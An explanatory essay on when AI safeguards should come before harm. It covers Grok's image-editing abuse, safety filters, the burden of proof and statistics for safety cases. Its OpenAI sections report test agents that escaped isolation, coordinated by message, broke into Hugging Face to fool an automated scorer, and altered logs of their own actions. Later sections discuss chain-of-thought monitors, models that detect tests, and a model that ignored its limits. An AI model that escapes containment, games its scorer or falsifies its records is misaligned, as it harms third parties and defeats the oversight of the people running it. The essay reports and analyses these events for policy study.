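Switching off an AI model that a hospital relies on could do similar harm. At present the harm would usually be smaller, because many users could go back to an earlier model. Delaying a new model withholds a benefit that people do not yet have, as slow drug approval does, but it doesn't take away something they already depend on.

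### How often are the alarms false?

Four famous cases can't show whether governments usually act too late or too strictly. The European Environment Agency tried to find a broader answer in two large reports, *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, published in 2001 and 2013. *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the first report, explains that the agency asked contributors when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what officials then did or failed to do.

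Asbestos is one of the worst examples. A British factory inspector described its harmful effects on workers in 1898, but Britain did not ban all use of it until 1999. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the consequences of the delays described in the report include hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The agency asked contributors to judge officials by what people knew at the time. This reduces the effect of hindsight but can't remove it, because the agency chose the cases knowing how they ended.

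Every case in the 2001 report was a *false negative*, a real danger that officials did not act on in time. The editors had invited industry to suggest *false positives*, cases where officials acted against a danger that turned out not to exist, but found none strong enough to include. Critics could fairly complain that a report made up only of failures to act was bound to recommend acting sooner.

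The 2013 report responded with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in which Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as overregulation and concluded that only four were genuine false alarms. One was the United States' attempt in 1976 to vaccinate everyone against a swine flu that never spread. Another was its 1977 requirement for warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that caused cancer in rats but turned out not to cause it in people. The other two were American restrictions on treating food with radiation, and extra planting of maize in 1971 to make up for a plant disease that did much less damage than officials had feared.

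The result depends heavily on how a false alarm is defined. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had imposed a measure and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the suspected risk was not real. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on roughly another third was still uncertain. If regulators had acted in a quarter of the uncertain cases and those risks eventually proved not to be real, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about eleven.

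The Scientific Alliance, in an undated article published by Cambridge Network, attacks the review on these grounds. It calls the judgement of confidence subjective and objects to the review classing genetically modified crops as uncertain cases. It says the review puts the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in the same group, and objects to that too. But Hansen and Tickner report that large studies found no link between that vaccine and autism, and they treat the scare as an alarm on which no government acted. They accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

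Their definition also leaves out rules that address a real danger but do too much harm in the process. Japan's shutdown wouldn't count as a false alarm however many people died in cold homes, because nuclear accidents do happen. Hansen and Tickner reject the American slowdown in nuclear construction as an example, partly because no law had imposed it and partly because utilities were already cancelling orders over rising costs before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. These are sensible reasons to doubt that fear alone stopped construction, but they don't show whether the country would have been safer with more reactors.

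A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many precautionary rules there were in total. Hansen and Tickner took most of the 88 cases from a few books and websites by critics of regulation, so four out of 88 is the share of those complaints that they upheld, not the share of precautionary rules that proved unnecessary. Estimating the second share would require a fair sample of all such rules. The four-in-88 figure also can't support their conclusion that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, because the two sets of cases came from different searches.

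Alarms that no government acted on are especially relevant to anyone who wants AI regulators to respond sooner. One was the claim that coffee causes pancreatic cancer. If officials had restricted coffee, the list of false positives would have been longer. Hansen and Tickner themselves suggest that false positives may be rare partly because regulators try so hard to avoid them. A government that started acting on weaker warnings should therefore expect to make more mistakes than the historical record shows.

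Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the mistakes do and how soon someone corrects them. Hansen and Tickner argue that people can usually detect overregulation quickly. That was true of swine flu, because everyone knew by the end of the season that the epidemic had not come, but Congress kept the warning label on saccharin until 2000. A label is much less burdensome than a ban, though. American officials made a similar choice about nitrites, which protect cured meat from botulism but can form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 they ordered producers to use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound, which reduced the cancer risk without bringing back botulism.

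The swine flu programme was more harmful. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the programme ended, and some developed a dangerous nerve disorder. One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Officials who discussed this privately thought distributing it then would take too long. They had some reason to worry, because in the 1957 epidemic only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the large outbreaks began.

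In 1976 stockpiling the vaccine would have been the better choice, because nobody turned out to need the injections. Officials would have paid for the safeguard early but delayed the injections, which could hurt people. An AI developer that keeps a model on its own servers can often do this more easily than a health service, because it can build and test a filter in advance and then switch it on for everyone within hours.

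## What happened in AI when safeguards came late, and when they came early?

In December 2025 the social media site X gave its users a button for editing any photo on the site with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. X could have blocked requests to undress people before it launched the button, but did so only three weeks after the launch, when Grok's account had already posted millions of sexualised images.

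### Grok's image editor

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 14, 2025 | Fifteen advocacy groups warn American officials about Grok's image tools |
| December 24 | Users notice the edit button and warn about misuse |
| December 31 | Musk posts a picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| January 2, 2026 | A post from Grok's account admits "lapses in safeguards" |
| January 8 | X limits Grok's image tools on the site to paying users |
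| January 14 | X announces a block on images of real people in revealing clothing |

People had predicted this harm quite precisely. In early August 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting that could produce nudity. *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), a joint letter from the Consumer Federation of America and other groups, notes that the setting did not yet work on real photos that users uploaded, and warns that lifting this limit would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

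The December button, a different feature, exposed real people's photos to much the same abuse. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) reports that the button was on by default, with no way to opt out, and that X did not notify people when somebody edited their pictures.

This risk was already known. People had been making fake pornography of real women for years, and according to the August letter, 38 American states already had laws against AI-generated versions. The letter also quotes a journalist who found that Google's and OpenAI's video generators had safeguards against such pornography. xAI seems to have put few people on the problem. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

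Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran AI models over 525,000 of the images, checked some by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, put the share at 65%, counting sexualised images of men and children as well as women.

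The center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is rougher, because it is based on 101 found in a random sample of 20,000. The center also counted pictures of people in swimwear, so some of the 23,000 may fall outside the legal definition of child sexual abuse material, although Vergnolle applies that term to all of them.

The delay lasted 21 days, from December 24 to January 14. The January 2 post quoted in Fatimah (2026), *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, suggests that X knew of the problem within nine days. That is weak evidence by itself, since the chatbot writes many of the account's posts. But Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on January 5, so the company certainly knew by then and still took nine more days. Outsiders can't tell how much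 of that time X spent deciding what to do and how much it spent building a filter. However, X could have limited the feature to paying users on the first day, since that didn't require inventing anything.

A safeguard that was only a week late would have prevented most of the harm. The images from the nine days before the surge make up less than 7% of the 18-day total. If the share of sexualised images was similar throughout, a working filter that started on December 31 could have stopped about 93% of them. The harm grew about fourteenfold almost overnight, much faster than in the earlier example, where it doubled every few months.

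The January 14 block gave almost no protection to the people in the pictures, because X could delete posts but not the copies that other users had saved.

The first restriction made the images less common, but Fortune (2026) reported that experts, regulators and victims did not consider it a solution. Paying subscribers could still make them, although X could in theory identify those users more easily. After the second restriction, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block applied only to Grok's account on X. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the separate Grok app reportedly kept undressing real people in images.

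Later filters seem to have helped. Researchers told WIRED that this kind of image appears to have become less common since January, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. But in October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. So nine months of reactive safeguards had not fully stopped the misuse that prompted them, let alone new kinds of misuse. The experiments with jailbreak filters suggest that a determined developer can do much better against a kind of request it has already seen.

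Governments took longer than X to act. Ofcom opened a formal investigation in January and had not reached a decision by mid-October. The European Union's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect on December 2, 2026, 343 days after users first noticed the button.

Before any of this happened, the EU's Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to look for risks in their own services and reduce them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because X had built it into the site. The European Commission's investigation was still open when she wrote in December. Advocates of more anticipatory rules have to explain why this one made so little difference. The most likely reason is that X decided for itself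 what to assess.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The next case is harder to classify, because OpenAI could have foreseen part of it and had seen warning signs of the rest.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because a test with them on would have underestimated what the models could do. It relied instead on a closed test environment. The models escaped from it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

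In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents begin leaving one another messages on a shared internal service |
| May 26 | Agents use the service to reach the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
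| July 5–6 | After an outage, OpenAI takes the compromised service offline and closes the routes it has found |
| July 7 | Testing resumes |
| July 8 | Agents get online again through a different flaw |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible and stops the tests |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises a separate analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

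OpenAI stopped the tests nine days after the first break-in on July 11, but the harm had become possible well before then. The delay was 55 days counting from May 26, when agents first reached the internet through the shared service. An OpenAI team had seen signs of trouble at about that time, so not all 55 days were spent detecting the problem. OpenAI writes that even in early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp that the message board existed or why it mattered. Because the people who could have acted lacked this information, the company was little better off than if no one there had known.

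Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the June 27 alarm as one of the main missed chances. Staff traced the alarm to the right test and worked out that agents were using the shared service to pass messages and move through the network, but they let the test continue. If they had paused the test until they understood what was happening, the intrusion two weeks later would probably not have happened. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

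OpenAI also found out partly by luck. The alarm on July 19 was about agents interfering with OpenAI's own systems. That interference had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, but while investigating it, OpenAI staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn what they had done elsewhere, although Hugging Face had already found traces of OpenAI's network in its own investigation.

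Some of the danger was foreseeable. Researchers had been warning about reward hacking since 2016, and METR had caught an OpenAI model doing it in 2025. The 2026 test was also likely to encourage reward hacking, because some of its tasks may have been impossible to solve honestly. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the hardest 22%.

OpenAI had not planned for cooperation between agents. Its controls were meant to isolate each run, but once agents could exchange messages, anything one discovered could help hundreds of others. This risk was arguably novel in April, but by July OpenAI had two months of evidence that agents were cooperating.

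On July 5 and 6, OpenAI blocked the routes that the agents had used and removed a shared password from new research work. Within three days, agents had found another flaw in the same service and another way to leave messages there. The repairs were competent and probably necessary, but they were built around the routes already used, and the agents still had the same reasons to look for new ones.

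Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, they were trying to find the test answers online. METR and Redwood told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers without solving the tasks as intended, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR and Redwood are right, hiding the answers more carefully would have done little to prevent the attack.

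Afterwards, OpenAI cut back internet access across its research systems and put high-risk code behind two independent layers of network isolation. It also expanded automated monitoring of its agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work. If the monitors raise a severe alarm and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. This rule addresses what went wrong on June 27 by no longer letting staff carry on when an alarm is unexplained.

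Most of these safeguards are general, so they are more likely than the July repairs to work against an unfamiliar problem. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate already knowing what to look for. METR and Redwood also found that agents had altered records of their own actions to deceive the scorer, and agents that learn to do this might also deceive a monitor. A day's warning also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had two weeks to act in June.

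OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and controls it uses in its coding product cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the baseline. It therefore had useful safeguards ready but had left them out of the test. It had a reason for leaving out some of them, but their absence made it much more important to isolate the test from outside systems.

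### Harm that nobody notices for weeks

Another case took longer to come to light. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government 84 days after the access, on September 10.

OpenAI took between 44 and 74 of those days to detect the problem, depending on when in August it found out. If it had told the government that same day, officials would have heard 10 to 40 days sooner. But detection alone took at least twice as long as the whole delay in Grok's case. A single agent visiting a website it shouldn't can look like ordinary traffic, which makes it harder to notice than hundreds of thousands of public images a day.

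A safeguard may have been in place sooner than these dates suggest. On July 20, OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face intrusion by at first blocking all outside network access from the research environment involved. If the agent in the Medicare case had run in that environment, this broad block also closed the route it had used, before anyone knew about that case.

Other AI companies also had undiscovered cases. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's incidents dated back to April, about three months before it disclosed them. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its rivals to check their own records. If so, the disclosure worked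 much like the near-miss reports that other industries share, except that these incidents were actual intrusions.

### Safeguards for a danger that tests could not rule out

Developers have acted earlier against biological weapons. On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its previous models. The company had promised to add them once a model could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A promise to add stated safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability is called an *if-then commitment*.

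Anthropic switched on the protections for Opus 4 as a precaution, without having established that the model had reached that point. It had ruled out the danger for earlier models but decided it could no longer do so. In one trial, described in the model's system card, people without special expertise drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 scored about 63% on average, compared with about 25% for those with only the internet. The trial was small, and someone with a good plan would still be far from having a working weapon. The protections included filters that check requests and answers for help with such weapons, and tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights.

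OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It rated the model "High" for biological risk, its category for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. Before the launch, testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found several ways around the new filters, and OpenAI fixed the ones they reported.

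In both cases there was no delay, at least for this danger and as far as anyone knows. The companies managed this because they had named the danger years before and had already built most of the protection. Anthropic had spent months developing its filters and inviting people to break them. If it had started this work when the Opus 4 results came in, it would have had to choose between holding the model back and releasing it unprotected.

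In tests that Anthropic published in February 2025, an early version of its filters cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's training from 86% to 4.4%. The measured drawbacks were modest. The filters raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, or roughly 3,800 per million, and running them took about 24% more computing power. A later version, published in 2026, needed only about 1% more computing power and refused fewer harmless requests.

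An average like this doesn't show who gets refused. A virologist might run into a filter for biological weapons every week, while somebody planning a holiday will never notice it. Both companies have made exceptions for vetted researchers, which helps a scientist at a large university more than a student or someone at a small laboratory abroad. The figures also leave out research that people gave up on after a refusal, a loss that is hard to see.

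### Holding back a whole model

Anthropic went further than filtering with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. When Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, it gave access to only around 50 organisations, including several of the largest technology companies, so they could find and repair flaws before other developers had models with similar abilities.

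The restriction therefore kept the model away from most potential attackers and gave defenders a head start, which is valuable because many organisations are slow to install fixes. But Anthropic gave up sales. Big companies that already had good security teams got the model first, and businesses outside the chosen group could not check their own software with the best tool available.

Bloomberg reported on April 21 that a few people had got around the restriction through one of Anthropic's outside vendors and had been using the model without permission since the day of the announcement. They reportedly had not used it for cyberattacks, and Anthropic said it was investigating. If the report is right, the safeguard was in place on time but failed to keep some people out for two weeks. A delay ends when a safeguard works, which may be later than when it is announced. Still, access by a handful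 of curious outsiders is much less dangerous than a public release, and Anthropic could cut them off because it had kept the model on computers that it or its partners controlled.

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

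This was an anticipatory safeguard for the people who would have used GPT-6.1 Astra, because it came before the model could harm them. It was also partly a reaction to July, when OpenAI learned what agents that ignore their limits can do. Many safeguards similarly come too late for one model but in time for the next. The delay presumably lost OpenAI some business, but its customers kept the models they already had.

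Withholding a model from release protects the public only from harms the release would cause. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never intended for release, and the harm happened during a test meant to make OpenAI's models safer. A company that withholds a model but tests it internally with its filters off still needs good safeguards around those tests.

### Why a clean record is weak evidence

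No biological attack is publicly known to have involved Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent. The safeguards may be the reason, but there are other possible explanations. Perhaps nobody dangerous tried. Perhaps some people did get useful answers and then failed in the laboratory, or are still working on an attack. The models may also have been less helpful than the companies feared, in which case the safeguards were unnecessary.

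These explanations are very hard to tell apart when the harm is rare. In the earlier example, a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a good safeguard cuts that to 0.2%. Suppose someone initially thinks a safeguard is equally likely to be good or useless. After one year without a catastrophe, they should put the chance that it is good at barely more than 50%. After ten such years, they should put it at only about 54%, because even with a useless safeguard there was an 82% chance of avoiding a catastrophe for that long.

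For the same reason, ten years without an attack wouldn't show that the companies overreacted and wasted money on the safeguard, any more than it would show that they succeeded.

Common harms are much easier to study. X's restriction of January 8 sharply reduced the number of images that Grok posted, and the drop was visible within days. Some of the drop may have happened anyway as users got bored, but a before-and-after comparison is still far better evidence than anyone has about biological weapons. But the comparison exists only because X acted late. If X had blocked these requests on December 24, there would have been no scandal and no drop, and some users would probably have complained that the filter was prudish.

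Late safeguards have an unfair advantage in public debate. Their benefits show up in the figures, and people blame the harm they failed to prevent on whoever misused the technology. The drawbacks of early safeguards, such as refused requests and lost sales, are visible from the first day, while their benefits may never be. A manager will find it easier to justify a safety budget after an accident.

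Attacking an early safeguard, as Anthropic and the UK testers did, is a better way to judge it than waiting to see what happens. A fall from 86% to 4.4% is good evidence that a filter blocks most of the attacks in the test. The filter's benefit also depends on how many real people would have used the answers to build a weapon, which the test doesn't measure. Companies can also study blocked requests for signs of serious intent, though a worried parent, a novelist and a terrorist may all type much the same question about a poison.

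Comparing similar models with and without safeguards would also help. If open-weight models that people had retrained to refuse less matched Opus 4's knowledge of biology and circulated for years without an attack, that would suggest that the original danger was smaller than Anthropic feared, or at least that something other than a filter was preventing attacks. This evidence would be weak, for the reason given above, and an attack would settle the question much sooner.

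Almost everything known about the early measures comes from the companies that took them, which chose the tests and have an interest in looking careful. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI at least gave outsiders about 1,300 agent transcripts, and METR and Redwood explained the agents' motives differently than OpenAI had. Nobody has done a comparable investigation of a catastrophe that didn't happen, partly because it isn't obvious where to start looking.

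## Should those who expand AI capability have to prove it safe?

In the United States and Europe, a company can usually release a more capable AI model without first persuading an official that it is safe. Anyone who wants to stop the release needs evidence of danger, and the company holds most of it. Some people want to reverse this by requiring the company to make the case for safety before release.

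Requiring those who expand AI capability to prove it safe is often described as shifting the *burden of proof*, which combines three rules: who must supply the evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens when it is inconclusive. Suppose a club wants to hold a concert on an old pier. The council could make the club pay for an engineer's report or send its own engineer. It could accept a report of no obvious cracks or require evidence that the pier can hold twice the expected crowd. If the engineer can't tell whether the pier is safe, the council still has to allow the concert or cancel it.

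The council can change one of these rules without changing the others. For instance, it could make the club pay for the report but allow the concert whenever the report is unclear. With a new risk, the rule for unclear results often matters most, because results are usually unclear.

In August 2026 OpenAI applied a strict version of that rule to itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for doing tasks well. Nobody had shown that this run would do harm, but OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. According to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, so the same company supplied the evidence and decided when there was enough.

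### Weak and strong precaution

Lawyers and diplomats have argued about the burden of proof for decades under the name *precautionary principle*. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, governments must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

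The Rio text is a weak version because it removes only one excuse for doing nothing. An official can still refuse to act because a measure is too expensive or the threat isn't serious. European ministers had adopted almost the same words at Bergen, Norway, in 1990, but without "cost-effective", so the Rio text made it slightly easier for governments to refuse.

Under a strong version of the precautionary principle, people who want to do something risky must show that it is safe before they start. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 took this position, writing that the burden of proof should fall on whoever proposes an activity, not on the public.

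Applied to AI, the weak version would stop a government from rejecting cheap checks on synthetic DNA orders merely because nobody had proved that AI helps people build biological weapons. The strong version would stop a developer from releasing a model until the developer had shown that the model gives no such help. Most people can accept the weak version, but it settles few disputes because hardly anyone in the AI debate demands full certainty before acting. People fight about the strong version because it would settle many more.

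### The party with the information

In a dissent at the International Court of Justice (1995), the Sri Lankan judge Christopher Weeramantry gave one of the clearest reasons for reversing the burden of proof. New Zealand had gone to the court in the 1970s to stop French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the Pacific. France promised to end those tests, so the court closed the case in 1974, but it allowed New Zealand to return if the basis of the judgment changed. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand came back, arguing that the tests could release radioactive material into the sea.

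Weeramantry pointed out that New Zealand had given the court what material it could, but France had the actual information. He thought the law could not protect the environment if the victim of a possible irreversible harm had to prove it with facts that only the other side held. New Zealand had asked, at a minimum, that France study the environmental effects before testing. Weeramantry reasoned that if the tests were as safe as France claimed, the study would confirm it and New Zealand's claim would fail.

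He thought New Zealand first had to make a plausible case, not just an accusation, and that it had done so. The court could then have considered temporary protection until France produced evidence to refute that case. He also cited a treaty on the north-east Atlantic that let France and Britain keep the option of dumping radioactive waste at sea only if they reported studies showing that the dumping would not endanger people or marine life.

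The court rejected New Zealand's request by 12 votes to 3. The United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation* explains that the majority did so because the 1974 judgment rested on a promise about atmospheric tests, so only new atmospheric tests could reopen it. Weeramantry's opinion is therefore not a legal precedent for reversing the burden of proof. But the majority did not need to consider his argument about evidence, and so did not refute it.

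That argument fits AI developers well in that they know much more about their models than outsiders do. But France presumably knew a good deal about its own bombs and test sites, while developers are often unsure what a new model will do. If nobody has the information, a court or regulator can't get it by asking a different party.

Reversing the burden of proof could still help, because it would encourage companies to test their models. If a company may release a model unless someone finds a danger, a thorough test can only delay the release, so a manager has a reason not to run it. If the company must first supply evidence of safety, skipping the test delays the release instead. The company can also produce this evidence more easily than anyone else, since it has the model, the computers and the staff who built it.

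### "No data, no market"

The European Union reversed part of the burden of proof for chemicals in a 2006 law known as REACH. Before REACH, companies had to test newly invented chemicals before selling them, but they could mostly keep selling the roughly 100,000 already on the market by 1981. This gave manufacturers a reason to stick with old chemicals that nobody had tested properly.

The "No data, no market" article of REACH requires any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year to register it and submit safety data. Companies that make or import larger quantities must submit more data.

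But once a company has registered a chemical by filing its data, it can usually sell the chemical without waiting for an official to agree that it is safe. If the authorities later want to restrict it, they generally have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk. Companies need permission in advance only for a few dozen especially dangerous substances, such as some that cause cancer. So although the EU now makes companies supply the evidence, most chemicals can generally stay on sale when that evidence is unclear, as they could before.

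Doing the same for AI would be a fairly modest step. Developers would have to run certain tests and hand over the results, but they could then release the model unless officials found a reason to object. Officials would also have to read the results. The European Chemicals Agency has repeatedly found registrations with missing safety information, and at first the law required it to check only 5% of them.

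### How small does the risk have to be?

"Proof" in this debate can't mean certainty, because nobody can prove that a useful technology will never hurt anyone. A regulator could instead allow a step if

p × L < B

where p is the probability of a disaster, L is the loss it would cause and B is the benefit of going ahead. Suppose a new model would bring society $1 billion in benefits but could cause an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. L is 1,000 times B, so p must be below 0.1%. If L were a million times B, p would have to be below one in a million.

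The answer can change a lot depending on who does the calculation. Suppose the developer would receive the whole $1 billion, but is worth only $100 billion and can't lose more than that. For the developer, L is just 100 times B, so it could accept a 1% chance of disaster, ten times as much as society should. It could reach this figure without being reckless or dishonest, just by leaving out losses that would fall on other people.

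The formula also stops working if someone treats the loss as infinite, as they might for human extinction. Then no step passes unless its risk is exactly zero, and no alternative passes if it leaves any chance of extinction by another route. Anyone using the formula has to set a limit on L, and people will disagree about what it should be.

### How many clean trials would be enough?

Suppose a developer runs n trials and sees no failures. If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because a larger p would make the clean record quite surprising. For large n the answer is

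p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. To show that it is at most one in a million, the developer needs about three million. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the 0.1% figure.

A developer can run three million trials on a model by having software send the prompts and check the answers. It would be much harder to find even 3,000 volunteers to try planning a biological attack under supervision.

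The larger problem is deciding what counts as a trial. The p in the first formula is the chance that the model causes a disaster at any point during its use, but a test prompt represents only one conversation. Suppose people will have a billion conversations with the model, and a failure in any of them would be disastrous. To keep the total risk below 0.1%, the failure rate per conversation must be below about one in a trillion. To show this, the developer would need three trillion test conversations without a failure, which is 3,000 times as many conversations as the model will ever have in use.

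Most failures are far less serious than a disaster, so a developer can learn a lot from smaller tests. But anyone who claims that testing alone rules out a very rare disaster has probably considered only a small part of a model's lifetime.

### Why a new danger spoils the trials

The calculation also requires the trials to be representative, meaning that they resemble real use closely enough for the failure rates to match. A delivery driver might complete 3,000 trips around a flat town in summer without an accident. This is good evidence that her next trip across town will be safe, but little evidence that she will be safe on her first icy mountain road.

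With a novel risk, testers don't know which conditions are dangerous. Suppose 2% of real use is unlike anything in the tests, and the model fails in a tenth of those cases. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.2%, twice the 0.1% upper bound that 3,000 trials without a failure seemed to establish. Another 3,000 such trials would lower the calculated bound without making the model safer.

Even a very long record of good behaviour by single agents would have been poor evidence of what the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face would do together.

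Misuse makes safety harder to prove, because an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random and may try thousands until one works. A model that can recognise a test may also behave differently during it. A clean record for a developer's last model is only limited evidence that the next one is safe, because the developer built the next one to do things the last one couldn't.

### Safety cases

High-risk industries often require a full safety case rather than trials alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context limits what the developer has to show. It is much easier to argue that a model is safe for 500 vetted biologists to use without internet access than that it is safe for anyone to download and alter.

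A safety case can also include arguments that don't depend on a long clean record. Clymer and colleagues set out several in 2024, including that a model lacks the ability to cause a disaster, that barriers would stop it if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try. As models improve, the first argument gets harder to make, and the developer has to rely more on the other two.

Barriers can reduce the number of trials a developer needs. Suppose an agent must get past two barriers to reach the outside world, and each barrier fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both barriers fail together once in a million attempts. The developer can then test each barrier about 3,000 times, for a total of 6,000 tests, instead of testing the whole system three million times.

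But this estimate depends heavily on the barriers being independent. An agent clever enough to break the first barrier may be unusually good at breaking the second. If the second fails in 1% of the cases where the first has failed, the combined failure rate is one in 100,000, ten times what the developer estimated. A safety case doesn't remove this problem, but it requires the developer to write the assumption down, so critics can challenge it.

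In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) propose evidence that ordinary trials can't provide. Testers could prepare 100 models that give identical answers in the test, after training some of them to disobey when nobody seems to be watching, without telling the developer how many. The developer would have to identify the deceptive ones by examining the models' internal workings. If it could do this reliably, the same method might show whether a new model was behaving well only because it detected the test.

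They admitted in 2024 that research on models' internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully support such an argument. Developers have since used some of that research. By August 2026, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitoring included classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, that it produces. These classifiers may help catch bad behaviour as it happens, but using the same signals to show that a model has no hidden aims is much harder.

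A safety case can also look thorough and be badly wrong. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, was full of errors and had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe. They tried to document the plane's safety when they should have been looking for ways it could fail.

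### Five proposals compared

People who want AI developers to bear more of the burden of proving safety disagree about almost everything else. The table compares five proposals from 2024 to 2026.

| Proposal | Who supplies the evidence | Standard | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative safety (2024) | The developer | Risk below a limit that regulators set | The developer may not go ahead |
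| California's SB 1047 (2024) | The developer, with yearly outside audits | Reasonable care to avoid causing mass harm | Release can go ahead, but the state may sue |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Nobody in particular | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | The ban stays in place |
| Amodei's power to block releases (2026) | Approved outside testers | No unacceptable risk in four areas | Not clearly settled |
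| OpenAI's training safety cases (2026) | The team that trains the model | Senior managers are satisfied | Any one reviewer can stop the run |

Wasil and colleagues come closest to the strong precautionary principle. They want regulators to choose categories of risk and set an acceptable limit for each, and developers to show that they stay below those limits. As an illustration, they suggest limits of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock.

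These limits would need a unit before anyone could apply them. Nuclear regulators, the model for these limits, set the limit for core damage at one accident per reactor in 10,000 years. But "one in 100,000" could mean per model, per company or per year. If it meant per model, and companies released 50 such models a year, the combined annual risk could approach 1 in 2,000.

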